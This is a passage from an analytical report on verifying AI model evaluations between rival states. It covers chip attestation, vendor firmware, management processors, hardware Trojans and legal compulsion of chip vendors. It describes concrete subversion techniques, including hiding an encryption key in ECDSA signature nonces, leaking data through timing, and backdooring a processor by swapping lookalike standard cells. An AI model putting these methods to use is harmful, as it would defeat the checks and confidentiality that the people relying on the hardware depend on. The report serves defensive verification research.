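If code must stay private, Baker and colleagues suggest that the two states create the reference values together by simulating a compliant startup inside an enclave or similar technology. They acknowledge elsewhere that such technology is secure only on hardware and software that the inspecting state has other reasons to trust. So the two states would need one trustworthy machine before they could use this method to check another.

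Split signing keys are the only measure in the table that could stop a vendor from installing firmware that misreports on a chip. In the simplest version, the secret key is the sum of two random numbers, each held by a different party. Neither number alone reveals anything about the key, and the holders can compute a signature together without bringing the two numbers to one place. If Intel held one number and China the other, Intel could not approve firmware or certify a chip by itself.

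Baker and colleagues mention the simpler step of revoking the vendor's key and letting the inspecting state approve firmware instead. That would reassure China but alarm the American laboratory, because China could then sign firmware that leaked the weights. A split key avoids this because each side can block the other's firmware. Both approaches need chips that stop accepting the vendor's old key, and the vendor designs the circuit that controls which keys a chip accepts.

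A Chinese official who countersigned chip certificates on Intel's word would make them no more trustworthy, so Chinese inspectors would have to see each chip or watch Intel make it. They would also need the source code of each firmware release and time to study it. Co-signing firmware would let Beijing veto security updates, and Intel and Nvidia are unlikely to accept that for all their customers, so joint keys make sense only for a separate batch of chips reserved for verification.

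A physical inventory ties certificates to machines that someone has seen. In Sakurai's scheme, the organisation that runs a data centre signs a list of its chips' identifiers, and a verifier rejects any attestation from a chip that is not on the list. Sakurai designed the scheme to stop an attacker from passing off a machine on their own workbench as one in a guarded data centre. The extra check took about five milliseconds on an Intel TDX machine. Intel has a similar scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements, for its own chips.

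Both schemes rely on the owner's word, and in the running example the owner is the American host. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, which Sakurai also describes, comes closer to what rival states need. In it, several independent organisations keep a shared register of chips and their locations. Members may have to witness a machine in person, and a majority must vote for each addition to the register.

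An inventory of identifiers would rule out invented chips and real chips in the wrong building. But Sakurai relies on the vendor to link each key to the right identifier, and a dishonest vendor could certify a false key under a listed chip's identifier. Chinese inspectors could prevent this by also recording each chip's public key, using their own software on a server disconnected from any network. Sakurai decided against matching keys because they change with every firmware update, which would burden a cloud company with a large fleet. Two states that had agreed on a few dozen servers and a fixed firmware version could match them. To fake an attestation, Intel would then need a copy of the key already inside the chip, since certifying a new one would no longer work.

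None of the four measures deals with a copied secret, because the vendor may have made the copy before the agreement existed. Copying has to be prevented when the chip is made. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) proposes deriving a chip's key from tiny physical differences between its transistors, which the manufacturer cannot predict or reproduce in another chip. Circuits that do this are called physically unclonable functions, and they are already common in small connected devices. They need error correction because heat and ageing alter the readings, and researchers have reconstructed the key from one design by examining it with an electron microscope. An inspecting state would also have to confirm that the finished chip contains such a circuit and cannot sign with a second key that the vendor knows.

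## Management processors that owners cannot inspect

Firmware that misreports what a chip is running would most likely run on a management processor, a small processor built into a CPU, a GPU or the chips around them. It runs the vendor's firmware with more privilege than the owner's software. Intel's Management Engine is the best known and has attracted the most suspicion, including a public accusation from a Chinese industry body, but enclaves depend on it least. AMD's and Nvidia's equivalents handle the keys that protect an enclave's data, so they would be more useful to a dishonest vendor.

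### What Intel's engine does

Intel's Management Engine, now called the Converged Security and Management Engine, is in the chipset, the chip that connects the CPU to network ports, storage and other devices. It has its own processor, memory and operating system, and Intel has included it in nearly all its chipsets since 2008.

In a white paper, Intel (2022) describes three jobs for its management processor. It starts the machine by setting the clocks and loading firmware into other components, including the power controller, which the main CPU needs to boot. It provides security services, such as support for disk encryption. On some business computers it also runs Active Management Technology (AMT), which lets a company's IT staff control a computer remotely, even when it is switched off, as long as it has power and a network connection.

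Almost everything that passes between the CPU and external devices goes through the chipset. The Moscow security company Positive Technologies concluded from this, in *Disabling Intel ME 11 via undocumented mode*, that Intel's Management Engine can reach almost all the data on a computer. The company later described the engine's access to memory as unrestricted in *Last barrier destroyed, or compromise of Fuse Encryption Key*.

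Enclaves are designed to withstand that kind of access. A device in the chipset should be able to read only the encrypted form of a TDX enclave's memory, and TDX's attestation keys do not come from the engine. When Intel (2020) published details of a serious flaw in the engine, it also listed CPU-based security technologies that the flaw did not affect. But the engine loads firmware into parts of the CPU during startup, and an inspecting state would want to know whether a malicious version of the engine could use that step to weaken an enclave.

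Enclaves do not need remote management, and Intel says that its servers do not support AMT. Operators of servers like the one in the running example normally use a baseboard management controller instead, a chip on the motherboard that lets them restart the machine or reinstall its operating system remotely. Enclave designers assume that an attacker may already control this chip.

### AMD's and Nvidia's equivalents

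The AMD Secure Processor, an Arm core, starts before the main cores and prepares the platform for them. It signs attestations, generates the key that encrypts each protected virtual machine's memory, and loads that key into the memory controller. The host's software sends it requests through a mailbox and cannot see inside the processor. Asad and colleagues list four duties for it, none of which involves remote administration. SEV-SNP cannot work without this processor, and malicious firmware on it could leak every key it generates.

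Nvidia's GPU System Processor (GSP) starts up the GPU and manages its resources. Nvidia has published little about how the GSP supports enclaves. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) worked this out from patents, Nvidia's open-source driver code and the traffic between the driver and an H100. When a protected session starts, the driver and the GSP agree on a master secret and use it to derive all the keys that protect data travelling between the CPU and the GPU. Malicious GSP firmware could therefore learn those keys.

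Another small processor on the GPU, the Foundation Security Processor, checks Nvidia's signature on the GSP's firmware before letting it run. A further one, SEC2, decrypts incoming data and probably signs the attestation reports. Gu and colleagues could not be certain about the signing, because an Nvidia talk attributed it to the Foundation Security Processor while Nvidia's patents attribute it to SEC2. Nvidia's customers therefore cannot easily find out which processor signs their GPU's attestation reports.

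The owner can't avoid the GSP either. Nvidia supports confidential computing only with the open-source version of its kernel modules, the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system, and those modules depend on the GSP. Customers can read the modules' source code, but the GSP's firmware is closed.

Gu and colleagues also tested how much of the GPU remains visible to a host outside the enclave. They read all of the H100's main control space, about four million entries. In confidential mode, 99.78% of the entries returned zero, but 1,042 still returned other values. Nvidia has not published what most of its control registers do, so outsiders can't tell whether any of those 1,042 matter.

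### Who can read and replace the firmware

A host can install only firmware that the vendor has signed. Intel says it keeps the signing keys for its management engine in a hardware security module at a secured facility and changes them with each major generation.

Signing firmware does not hide its code, but the vendors also make the code hard to read. Intel compresses much of the engine's firmware using secret tables, which kept outsiders from analysing version 11 until Positive Technologies reconstructed the tables. *Insecure Until Proven Updated* (2019) found AMD's firmware inside motherboard updates for its Epyc servers and traced how the firmware handled one of the secrets fused into the chip. AMD has since published part of the firmware's source code for one server family. Nvidia distributes the GSP's firmware as signed files without source code.

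Even a full analysis of these files would not cover the first code to run, which is permanently built into the chip. Positive Technologies knew of no public way to read this code on Intel's engine and relied instead on pre-release firmware that appeared to contain a copy.

### The case against Intel's engine

Critics have claimed that the engine is too powerful, has dangerous flaws, and was built to give a state control over other people's computers.

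Intel's own documents support the claim about power. They describe the engine's role in startup, as well as signed tokens that unlock debugging on one identified chipset. Components are supposed to erase their secrets before the debugging interface opens. Even so, the tokens give Intel, and in some cases the computer's manufacturer, an official way to make one machine behave differently from the rest.

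The flaws are also well documented. In May 2017 researchers disclosed a flaw in AMT, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, that let an attacker log in remotely without the password. It did not affect machines without AMT. That November Intel confirmed flaws in the engine's firmware, including the version for servers. Attackers could use them to run code that the machine's user would not see, according to ITPro's *Intel security flaws put laptops, servers and storage at risk of hacking*. Intel had reviewed its source code after outside researchers reported some of the problems. In 2019 Intel itself found 87% of the engine flaws it dealt with, according to its *IPAS* (2020). That suggests a serious effort, although outsiders also had much less to work with.

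The claim about state control rests mostly on a setting that Positive Technologies found in August 2017. Files in Intel's tools for computer makers contained a field with the comment "High Assurance Platform (HAP) enable". HAP was a US National Security Agency (NSA) programme for building trustworthy computers. When the researchers turned the setting on, the engine started the hardware as usual and then stopped before launching its main programs. Intel replied that it had made the change for computer makers whose customer was evaluating the HAP programme, and that the setting had received limited testing and was "not an officially supported configuration". The Register's *Intel ME controller chip has secret kill switch* (2017) noted that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, had months earlier demanded a way for owners to disable the engine.

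On 16 October 2024 the Cybersecurity Association of China called for an official security review of Intel's products, partly because of this setting. A Reuters report carried by CNN (2024) described the association as an industry group with close ties to the state, and said it had alleged that Intel's embedded operating systems were vulnerable to NSA backdoors. The Chinese text, published by Kankan News, has a heading that accuses Intel of planting backdoors, but the argument below it is conditional: if the NSA switched off the engine in its own computers while everyone else's kept running, only the NSA would be protected, and it would have an ideal environment for surveillance.

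For its complaint about server management, the association examined the last firmware package for one Intel server motherboard, released in December 2022, and found web server software from March 2014. This is evidence of neglect, and an attacker could exploit the neglected software without Intel's help.

Intel answered the next day that it prioritized product safety and quality and would clarify any concerns with the authorities. It also said that it strictly followed local laws, according to the fuller version of the reply in Global Times' *Cyber Security Association of China calls for cybersecurity review of Intel products* (2024). The published reply did not address the engine or the HAP setting. Intel had earlier denied putting backdoors in its products and called the engine's critics misinformed.

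The HAP setting is weak evidence of a backdoor. An agency with a backdoor would want the setting for its own computers, but so would an agency that simply distrusted a large, closed program with so much access. Positive Technologies, whose discovery the association cites, favoured the innocent explanation that government agencies typically want to reduce the risk of leaks. The setting does show that Intel gave a US government programme a protection it did not openly offer other customers. A Chinese official could reasonably object to that without believing the rest of the accusation.

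The setting that stops the engine would not solve an inspector's problem, because the engine starts the CPU before it stops. Positive Technologies warned that flaws in the code it runs before stopping remain exploitable. Owners can't switch off AMD's and Nvidia's management processors without losing the enclave.

### What an isolated data centre prevents

People who fear remote control of a machine often propose disconnecting it. The two states could, for example, run their tests in a building with no internet connection or wireless equipment, unplug the baseboard management controller from any outside network, and search everyone who leaves for storage devices.

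In the running example, this would not help much, because the American host's staff can reach the server from inside the building and could send commands to a compromised management processor through its ordinary connections to the host's software.

Isolation is more useful when the vendor and the host answer to different governments. Suppose American inspectors test a Chinese model on AMD processors and Nvidia GPUs in an isolated building in China. Neither company, nor the US government acting through them, could send those chips a command during the test or copy the model out over the network. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is a terabyte, and the building has no connection that could carry it.

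The inspectors would have to bring in saved copies of the revocation information and reference values that Nvidia's attestation check normally fetches online. Intel engines up to version 14 also needed an internet connection to replace a compromised key, but later versions generate the replacement on the chip.

Disconnecting the machine from the network does not prevent behaviour that the vendor built in beforehand. AMD's Secure Processor measures every protected virtual machine as it starts, so malicious firmware could recognise the agreed test program by its fingerprint and interfere only with that program. China could test the machine for months with its own software, find nothing wrong, and then receive a false failure when the agreed program runs. False attestations also work offline if the vendor has prepared the keys or firmware in advance.

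Information can also leak through outputs that the states have agreed to release. A pass or fail carries one bit, and a whole-number score from 0 to 100 carries less than seven. The signature on an attestation can carry more. AMD's chips use a signature scheme called ECDSA, in which the chip picks a new secret number for each signature, normally at random. Anyone who knows the chip's signing key can calculate that number from the signature. Malicious firmware could therefore hide a message of up to 48 bytes in the number, and the signature would still be valid. AMD can almost certainly recompute the signing key, so it could read the message.

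Sending a terabyte this way would take about 21 billion signatures, so the weights are too large to leak like this. But a strong encryption key is only 32 bytes. If American intelligence had already copied the model in encrypted form, perhaps on its way to the building, one signature could carry the key to decrypt it.

China could close this route by checking the signature inside the building and letting only the pass or fail result leave. The American inspectors would then need to trust the device that checks it. Baker and colleagues propose external monitoring devices that both sides have vetted, partly because the suppliers of the AI chips may not be trustworthy. A similar device could check the signature. It should also release results at fixed times, since a compromised chip could leak information by speeding up or slowing down. Gu and colleagues found that the time the GSP takes to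 move data already reveals something about the size of large transfers, without anyone intending it.

### Firmware updates

Isolation also has to account for updates, because each one brings new vendor code into the building, possibly including code that the vendor's government has ordered since the agreement began. A vendor could build a chip without a control channel and add one through an update years later, so proof that Intel's engine had no backdoor in 2017 or 2024 would not rule out one added since.

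Customers can't easily take only the parts of an update that they want. Intel (2018) began issuing regular updates for its engine that combine security fixes with functional and performance changes, and computer makers deliver these to users. On some machines, new firmware permanently records its version in the chip's fuses, and the engine then rejects anything older. This stops attackers from bringing back a known flaw, but it would also stop a state from returning to the version it had studied.

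Nvidia supplies the GSP's firmware with each driver, and the driver loads it when the GPU starts. Because the driver runs inside the protected virtual machine, the two states can include the exact firmware file in the software they agree on and check that it matches the one other customers download. This helps inspectors only a little, because the driver passes the file through memory that the host can alter, and the GPU checks only that Nvidia signed the file it receives. The inspectors would still depend on the GPU to report accurately which version it loaded.

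Refusing all updates would keep out new vendor code, but the host could then exploit a growing list of known weaknesses. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen papers since 2022 on security flaws in AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX. In the running example, China needs the fixes because it distrusts the American host, but the companies that supply them are under the same government as the host.

The states could reduce this risk by accepting only updates that the vendor has released to all its customers, and by installing them on agreed dates with both sides present. If each side received the files several weeks before installation, its engineers could compare them with the previous version and look for unexplained changes. A vendor that wanted to cheat would then have to put its malicious code where thousands of customers and a rival's analysts might find it. An urgent security flaw would force the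 states to keep testing on a machine that the host might know how to break, install an update that nobody has had time to examine, or suspend the tests while they examine it.

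## Whether a state can check a finished chip for itself

Engineers can copy a firmware file and compare it with the one other customers received, but they can't do this with the circuits that run the firmware, which include the chip's permanent code and the logic that determines which signatures it accepts. If Chinese inspectors could see every transistor and wire in the American server, they would no longer have to trust Intel or Nvidia about what those circuits do. They would still have to trust that the vendors kept no copies of the chips' secret keys, because an image of a chip does not show this.

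### Taking a chip apart

A chip's transistors sit in a layer of silicon under many layers of metal wiring. The features are too small for an ordinary microscope, so inspectors use a scanning electron microscope, which captures only what is at or near the surface. One method is to photograph the top layer, strip it off, photograph the next, and continue down to the silicon. Harack and colleagues say the resulting map could in theory reveal the whole design, but they are unsure whether the steps are feasible. A quicker method is to grind and etch away the silicon from behind until the undersides of the transistors show. This reveals which logic gates are present but not most of the wiring between them. Both methods destroy the chip, so a state can't use a chip it has examined this way.

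X-rays and infrared light can pass through a chip without harming it. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) reports that these methods either require a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building, or may not show enough detail. Harack and colleagues conclude that nobody knows a non-destructive way to image a leading chip, which has tens of billions of transistors and dozens of layers, and they know of no way to prove that two chips are identical. A state could therefore open dozens of chips, find nothing wrong, and still have no guarantee about the ones it did not open.

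The inspectors also need something to compare the images with, normally the vendor's layout file. Nvidia and its Taiwanese chip manufacturer, TSMC, guard their designs and processes closely, and Harack and colleagues expect the companies' home governments to see disclosure as an economic and even a military risk.

Researchers have looked for ways to share less design data. *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (2026) describes software that was trained to identify circuit features using artificial images, which heavily distort the real design, and then worked on real images. In *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026), several participants trained such software together without exchanging their images, but an attacker could still reconstruct sensitive data from what they exchanged. Both papers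 are about training software to read images, and someone would still have to compare images of a particular Nvidia chip with Nvidia's layout to judge that chip.

### Small changes to a circuit

The inspectors would look for hardware Trojans, which are small malicious changes to a circuit. Chip designers assemble most logic from a library of ready-made blocks called standard cells, which each perform a simple operation such as AND or NOT. A Trojan might be a few extra cells in an unused space, or one cell swapped for another. In an enclave, it could disable the check that stops the host from reading protected memory.

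Some Trojans leave the visible layout intact. Manufacturers add traces of other elements to silicon, a process called doping, to control how each transistor conducts. Changing the doping can leave a transistor permanently on or off even though its shape and wiring look correct. If someone did this in the circuit that generates random numbers, an enclave's keys could become easy to guess. Dorschel and colleagues note that some electron-microscope techniques can reveal differences in doping, but they expect good images of a whole chip to be expensive and hard to obtain.

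### A test on four generations of chip

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested how well inspectors can find altered cells. They used four chips that Moos had designed, with features of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. Since nobody could alter the finished chips, the red team altered the design files, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* explains. The blue team then photographed the chips from behind and compared the images with the altered files, without knowing what the differences were or where to find them. Each chip had ten differences, four of them added cells and six replaced ones.

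| Feature size | Cells examined | Alterations found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 alterations and raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. Dust or debris caused 161 of the false alarms. The three alterations it missed were all replaced cells on the 28 nm chip, where a hair can hide a row of cells. The team was cautiously optimistic and expected cleaner rooms, better microscopes and machine learning to improve the results.

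The optimism seems fair for chips of this size, but AI chips are much larger and have finer features. The 28 nm images covered less than one square millimetre, whereas Nvidia's H100 covers 814. At the same speed, one microscope would need about three and a half years to photograph the transistor layer of a single H100, and the finer features would add to that. Microscopes built for imaging chips would be faster, though, and a state could buy many of them. At the same error rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce about 245,000 false alarms, and someone would have to investigate each one.

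### Cells that look alike

The 2023 study did not establish whether the misses came from poor images, which money can fix, or from the cells themselves. Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the same images to find out. Seen from behind, a cell's small metal connections appear as bright dots. They averaged the positions of these dots over 50 examples of each type of cell, which removed most of the noise, and then compared every pair of cells that had the same width but different functions.

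Their method found every cell the red team had replaced, including the three that the blue team had missed. But they also found pairs of cells with different functions and identical patterns of dots. The 28 nm library had five such pairs, the 90 nm and 40 nm libraries had one each, and the 65 nm library had none, although some of its pairs had nearly identical patterns. In most of the identical pairs, the two cells give opposite outputs. The red team had not swapped cells within these pairs, and an attacker who did would probably escape detection.

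Researchers put a backdoor into the design of Ibex, a small open-source processor core, using two swaps at 28 nm and three at 65 nm, with no change to the wiring. The altered processor treats every program as if it had the highest level of privilege, so any program could read secrets meant only for the firmware. Anyone who tested whether the processor refuses a forbidden request would notice this backdoor. One that stayed dormant until it received a secret signal would need many more swaps.

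Dorschel and colleagues did not manufacture the altered chip, and they say other kinds of imaging might tell the cells apart. As a cheap remedy, they propose that designers leave the lookalike cells out of sensitive chips. Two states could require this of a new chip built for verification, but it would not help them check the Nvidia and Intel chips already in use.

### When the vendor is the suspect

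Both studies assume that the original design is honest and that someone tampered with it later, for example at the factory. That assumption suits a vendor worried about its manufacturer, but in the running example the inspectors distrust the vendor. If Nvidia put a Trojan into its own design, every chip would match the layout file, and comparing them would not reveal the Trojan.

Chinese inspectors would therefore have to search the design as well. *ADVERSARIAL* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2026) presents software that searches a design without needing an untampered version for comparison. It takes the netlist, a list of a chip's logic gates and the connections between them, and rewrites it using only AND gates and inversions. It then learns which patterns of connection are common in the design and ranks the gates by how unusual their surroundings are, so an analyst can start with the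 most suspicious.

The largest design the researchers tested had 9.87 million nodes, and they believe their method is the first to work on designs with several million gates. But they estimate that modern chips have hundreds of millions to tens of billions of gates. The method also relies on a Trojan's connections being unusual, and it does not cover changes to the layout or the doping. An inspecting state would need both approaches, one to search the design for Trojans and one to check that the chip matches it. Nvidia would have to hand over its netlist for the search.

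### Opening a random sample

Since opening a chip destroys it, a state can open only some of its chips and draw conclusions about the rest. (Arms inspectors have long used random selection, as a later section describes.) Suppose there are *N* chips, someone has altered *m* of them, and the inspectors open *n*, chosen at random. Any one altered chip escapes with probability 1 − *n*/*N*. The chance that all *m* escape is roughly this number multiplied by itself *m* times, so:

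chance of catching at least one ≈ 1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)^*m*

If inspectors open 3,000 of 100,000 chips at random, each altered chip has a 97% chance of being missed. If 100 chips are altered, the chance that the inspectors miss all of them is about 0.97^100, or just under 5%, so they catch at least one about 95% of the time. If only one chip is altered, they catch it 3% of the time. To have a 95% chance of catching it, they would have to open, and so destroy, 95,000 chips.

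These figures assume the inspectors recognise every alteration they photograph. If they recognise each one with probability *r*, *n*/*N* in the formula becomes *r* × *n*/*N*.

| Altered chips among 100,000 | Caught if inspectors recognise every alteration | Caught if they recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 26% | 14% |
| 100 | 95% | 78% |

If the images can't show a change, such as a swap between lookalike cells, *r* is zero and a larger sample does not help. The states could estimate *r* by testing the inspectors. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, an online forum post, suggests planting deliberately altered chips in the sample, but this would need the manufacturer's help and could create new openings for an attack. Altering the design file instead, as the Bochum researchers did, would be safer because nobody would have to make a bad chip.

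How many chips a cheat needs to alter depends on the cheat's aim. Harack and colleagues argue that random inspection can seriously constrain a cheat who has to modify many chips, but not when a single modified chip could give someone access to the unencrypted data in a whole group of machines. The running example looks like the second case, because the test uses one server, and one modified GPU in it could leak the questions.

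The states could make this case easier by also choosing the server's chips at random. If they drew its eight GPUs from the same 100,000, the US government would have to alter about 8,300 of them to have an even chance of getting at least one altered GPU into the server. The inspectors would then need to open only 35 others to have a 95% chance of catching an altered one. This works only if the host cannot swap the GPUs after the draw and the inspectors can recognise the alteration. At the 2023 study's imaging speed, one microscope would still need about 120 years to image 35 H100s, compared with more than 10,000 years for 3,000. Sampling also doesn't help inspectors detect a Trojan that is part of the approved design.

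### Combining partial checks

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveyed countermeasures from design through to manufacture and concluded that no single one gives sufficient protection. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* cites this conclusion as a reason to avoid needing a jointly trusted processor, and describes the opponent as highly capable. Such an opponent might make changes that no software update can repair, such as hiding a Trojan in a circuit block that the vendor bought from another company, changing the doping, or replacing the piece of silicon inside a chip's package.

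Ilhan and colleagues recommend several layers of checks, with the strictest reserved for the chips where an attack would do the most damage. This suits verification between states fairly well, because a few dozen test servers could be checked in ways that would be too expensive for millions of ordinary chips. They also suggest neutral bodies that could verify chips without revealing the industry's secrets. Both states would have to trust such a body, and Nvidia would have to give it access to designs that very few outsiders now see.

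Some checks are possible only while the factory is making the chip. NIST's *Chip Traceability Viewpoint* (2026) summarises a meeting at which an IBM engineer described using production-line data to detect tampering during manufacture without destroying the chip. To use this method on Nvidia's chips, the inspecting state would need TSMC's production data and a reason to trust it. Speakers from Google and Microsoft said at the same meeting that cloud companies must verify that their hardware is authentic but can't do so alone. These companies are among the largest buyers of AI chips and have good relations with their suppliers, so a rival state should expect more difficulty.

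Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about checking finished chips, provided the designer discloses the design. In their approach, called hardware design attestation, inspectors would scan a chip's physical layout and check whether it matches the code in which engineers wrote the design. That code is much easier to read and analyse than a layout with billions of shapes, so inspectors could look for Trojans in the code and then confirm that the chip implements it.

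Baker and colleagues list the matching step as an open research problem. Design software rearranges the logic as it turns the code into gates and then into a layout, so whoever checks the match has to account for every rearrangement. The scan would have to cover the wiring as well as the cells, and the images would have to be good enough to tell lookalike cells apart and reveal changes in doping.

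They also call for open-source designs for the parts of a chip that check firmware at startup, run enclaves and resist physical tampering. Many experts would examine these designs, and chip companies would then have to build them into their leading products. Vendors would have to disclose less of their secret design. Nvidia, for example, could publish the block that holds the attestation key and keep its arithmetic circuits private. A manufacturer could perhaps also make that block easier to scan by building it with larger features and without lookalike cells.

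An open security block would do more for attestation than for confidentiality. Inspectors who could confirm that the block is sound would have good reason to believe its measurements of the firmware. But the weights and questions also pass, unencrypted, through the private arithmetic circuits, and a Trojan there could copy them without touching the block. To guard against that, inspectors would have to examine those circuits too, or make sure that nothing the chip copied could leave the building. Existing chips lack such a block, and Baker and colleagues accept that states may have to replace insecure AI chips. They expect checks that rely on the chips' own security features to remain possible to circumvent until this research makes substantial progress.

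## What home governments can order a vendor to do

Inspectors cannot yet check a finished chip for themselves, so trust in the chip depends heavily on whether its vendor could refuse an order to cheat. A government might order the vendor to hand over data, hand over a key, sign something, or stay silent. In the running example, the US government would gain little by ordering Intel to hand over data, because Intel never receives the Chinese evaluators' questions. The American cloud company receives them, but only in encrypted form. A copy of the server's provisioning secret, a false certificate or signed malicious firmware would be far more useful. The government would also want Intel to keep the order secret, because the evaluators would not send their questions if they heard about it.

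### American orders for data and keys

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets US intelligence agencies require American communications and cloud companies to hand over the messages of people the agencies believe are foreigners abroad. Chinese evaluators who sent their questions from Beijing would fit that description, and the law covers companies like the American host.

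In April 2024 Congress widened the definition of a covered provider to include other service providers with "access to equipment that is being or may be used to transmit or store" communications. It did so after the surveillance court had ruled in secret that one company, reportedly a data centre operator, fell outside the old definition. The Justice Department promised to use the new wording only for companies of that type, but the statute does not contain that limit. No published ruling settles whether the definition covers chip vendors. A vendor that only sells processors can argue that it has no access to its customers' machines. That argument is weaker for vendors such as Intel and Nvidia, which also run online services that check attestations.

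Section 702 formally lapsed on 12 June 2026, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation celebrated in *Victory! 702 has Expired!* (McKinney, 2026). The lapse has changed little so far because the surveillance court approved the programme for another year in March 2026, and collection can continue until that approval runs out. Companies must still comply, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the Attorney General asked Congress to restore the law. By mid-November, Congress had not decided whether to do so through the annual defence bill.

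An older part of FISA may matter more to chip vendors. Once a judge approves surveillance of a particular foreign agent, the court can order a phone company, a landlord or any "other specified person" to give "technical assistance" and keep it secret. A Chinese government evaluator would probably qualify as a target. The wording is not limited to communications companies, so it might cover Intel. No court has publicly ruled on whether "technical assistance" includes surrendering a chip's secret or signing a false certificate.

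National security letters are narrower. The FBI can send them without a judge's approval, but it can use them to demand only customer and billing records from communications companies, not message contents or encryption keys. The letters usually come with a gag order, which the recipient can challenge in court. A federal appeals court upheld the gag rules in 2017, so the government's power to impose secrecy is more legally settled than its power to demand encryption keys.

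The closest public precedent for an order to hand over a key involved Lavabit, a small encrypted email service. In 2013 the FBI wanted to monitor one of its users, and a court ordered the owner, Ladar Levison, to surrender the private keys that protected every customer's traffic. He gave them up after the court began fining him, and closed the service. An appeals court upheld the penalty in 2014 without deciding whether the government could lawfully demand the keys, because Levison had not raised that argument in time. A demand for Intel's company-wide signing key would likewise expose all its customers. A judge might find it easier to approve a demand for one server's provisioning secret, which would expose only that server.

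### The order to sign software for Apple's phone

The All Writs Act of 1789 lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" for carrying out their other powers. In February 2016 a magistrate judge in California used it to order Apple to help the FBI unlock an employer-owned iPhone used for work by a gunman who had helped kill 14 people in San Bernardino. The FBI wanted a special version of Apple's software that would remove the limits on guessing the passcode. It could not supply this itself because the phone accepted only software that Apple had signed. The order allowed Apple to tie the software to that phone's unique identifier so it would not run on others.

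In 2016, a US court used the All Writs Act to order Apple to write and sign software that would weaken the protection on one iPhone. A chip vendor could receive a very similar order, for validly signed firmware that weakens one server's protection. Apple refused, arguing that the work would take six to ten people two to four weeks, that the Act did not authorize such an order, and that forcing it to write and sign code violated its freedom of speech. The FBI dropped the case in March after someone else found a way into the phone. A magistrate judge in Brooklyn had already refused a similar request about another iPhone. No appeals court has ruled on the issue.

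In a 1977 case about a telephone company, the Supreme Court considered how closely the company was connected to the investigation, how heavy the burden on it would be, and whether the government needed its help. Intel would have a weaker case than Apple on burden, because Intel already signs debugging tokens for individual chipsets and certifying one more key would take very little work.

Intel could object more strongly than Apple could, because it would be deceiving a foreign government with a false vendor certificate, while Apple's software would have opened a phone without deceiving anyone. An American court might hesitate to compel Intel to issue a false certificate, especially if the United States had signed an agreement that depended on it. But an intelligence agency would probably take such a request to the surveillance court, which meets in secret and normally hears only the government's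 side. Intel could contest an order there, but the Chinese evaluators would not know the order existed.

### Orders to stop supplying

A government can also order a vendor to stop doing something. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a particular activity now requires an export licence. The company needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, wherever that person was, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models the same day.

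Lutnick justified the order by saying that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). A senior Commerce official later told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the order and that the law did not require a review (S&P Global, 2026).

Two weeks later the department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos again. In its letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the department noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". DW reported that Lutnick lifted the remaining controls after Anthropic agreed, among other commitments, to detect and address security risks proactively. The order to stop supplying the product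 therefore also gave the government a say in how Anthropic ran it.

*Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Just Security, 2026) called the breadth of the order unprecedented, although Commerce fairly regularly sends such letters to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) questioned whether export law lets the government decide who may use an AI system. The controls lasted less than three weeks, so the courts had little chance to rule on that question.

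The US government's power to restrict chip exports is well established. Nvidia disclosed in 2022 and again in 2025 that the government had told it to obtain licences before selling certain AI chips to China. If American inspectors were testing a Chinese model on AMD processors in China, the Commerce Department could probably impose a similar requirement to stop AMD from sending firmware updates there. Its power to stop AMD from issuing certificates is less clear, because anyone can download them and export rules generally exempt published information. But AMD might stop issuing them anyway rather than risk a penalty.

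A government could not use such an order to forge a test result, and the order would be hard to hide. Anthropic announced its order within hours, and Chinese engineers would notice if AMD's server stopped issuing certificates. Some members of Congress support the Chip Security Act, discussed in a later section, which would have vendors build more control into the chips themselves.

### What Chinese law requires

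If American inspectors tested a Chinese model on Chinese hardware, the vendor would be Huawei. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, passed in 2017, requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with law", and to keep any secrets they learn about that work. Under article 14, intelligence agencies "may require relevant organs, organisations and citizens to provide necessary support, assistance and cooperation".

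These articles cover every kind of company, so they clearly apply to chip vendors, whereas Section 702 might not. They don't mention data, keys or signatures, but "support" and "assist" could include any of them. Article 7 also imposes the duty of silence. Anyone who obstructs lawful intelligence work can be detained for up to 15 days, or prosecuted in serious cases. The law does not require a judge to approve a demand, and no public court case has tested what a company may refuse.

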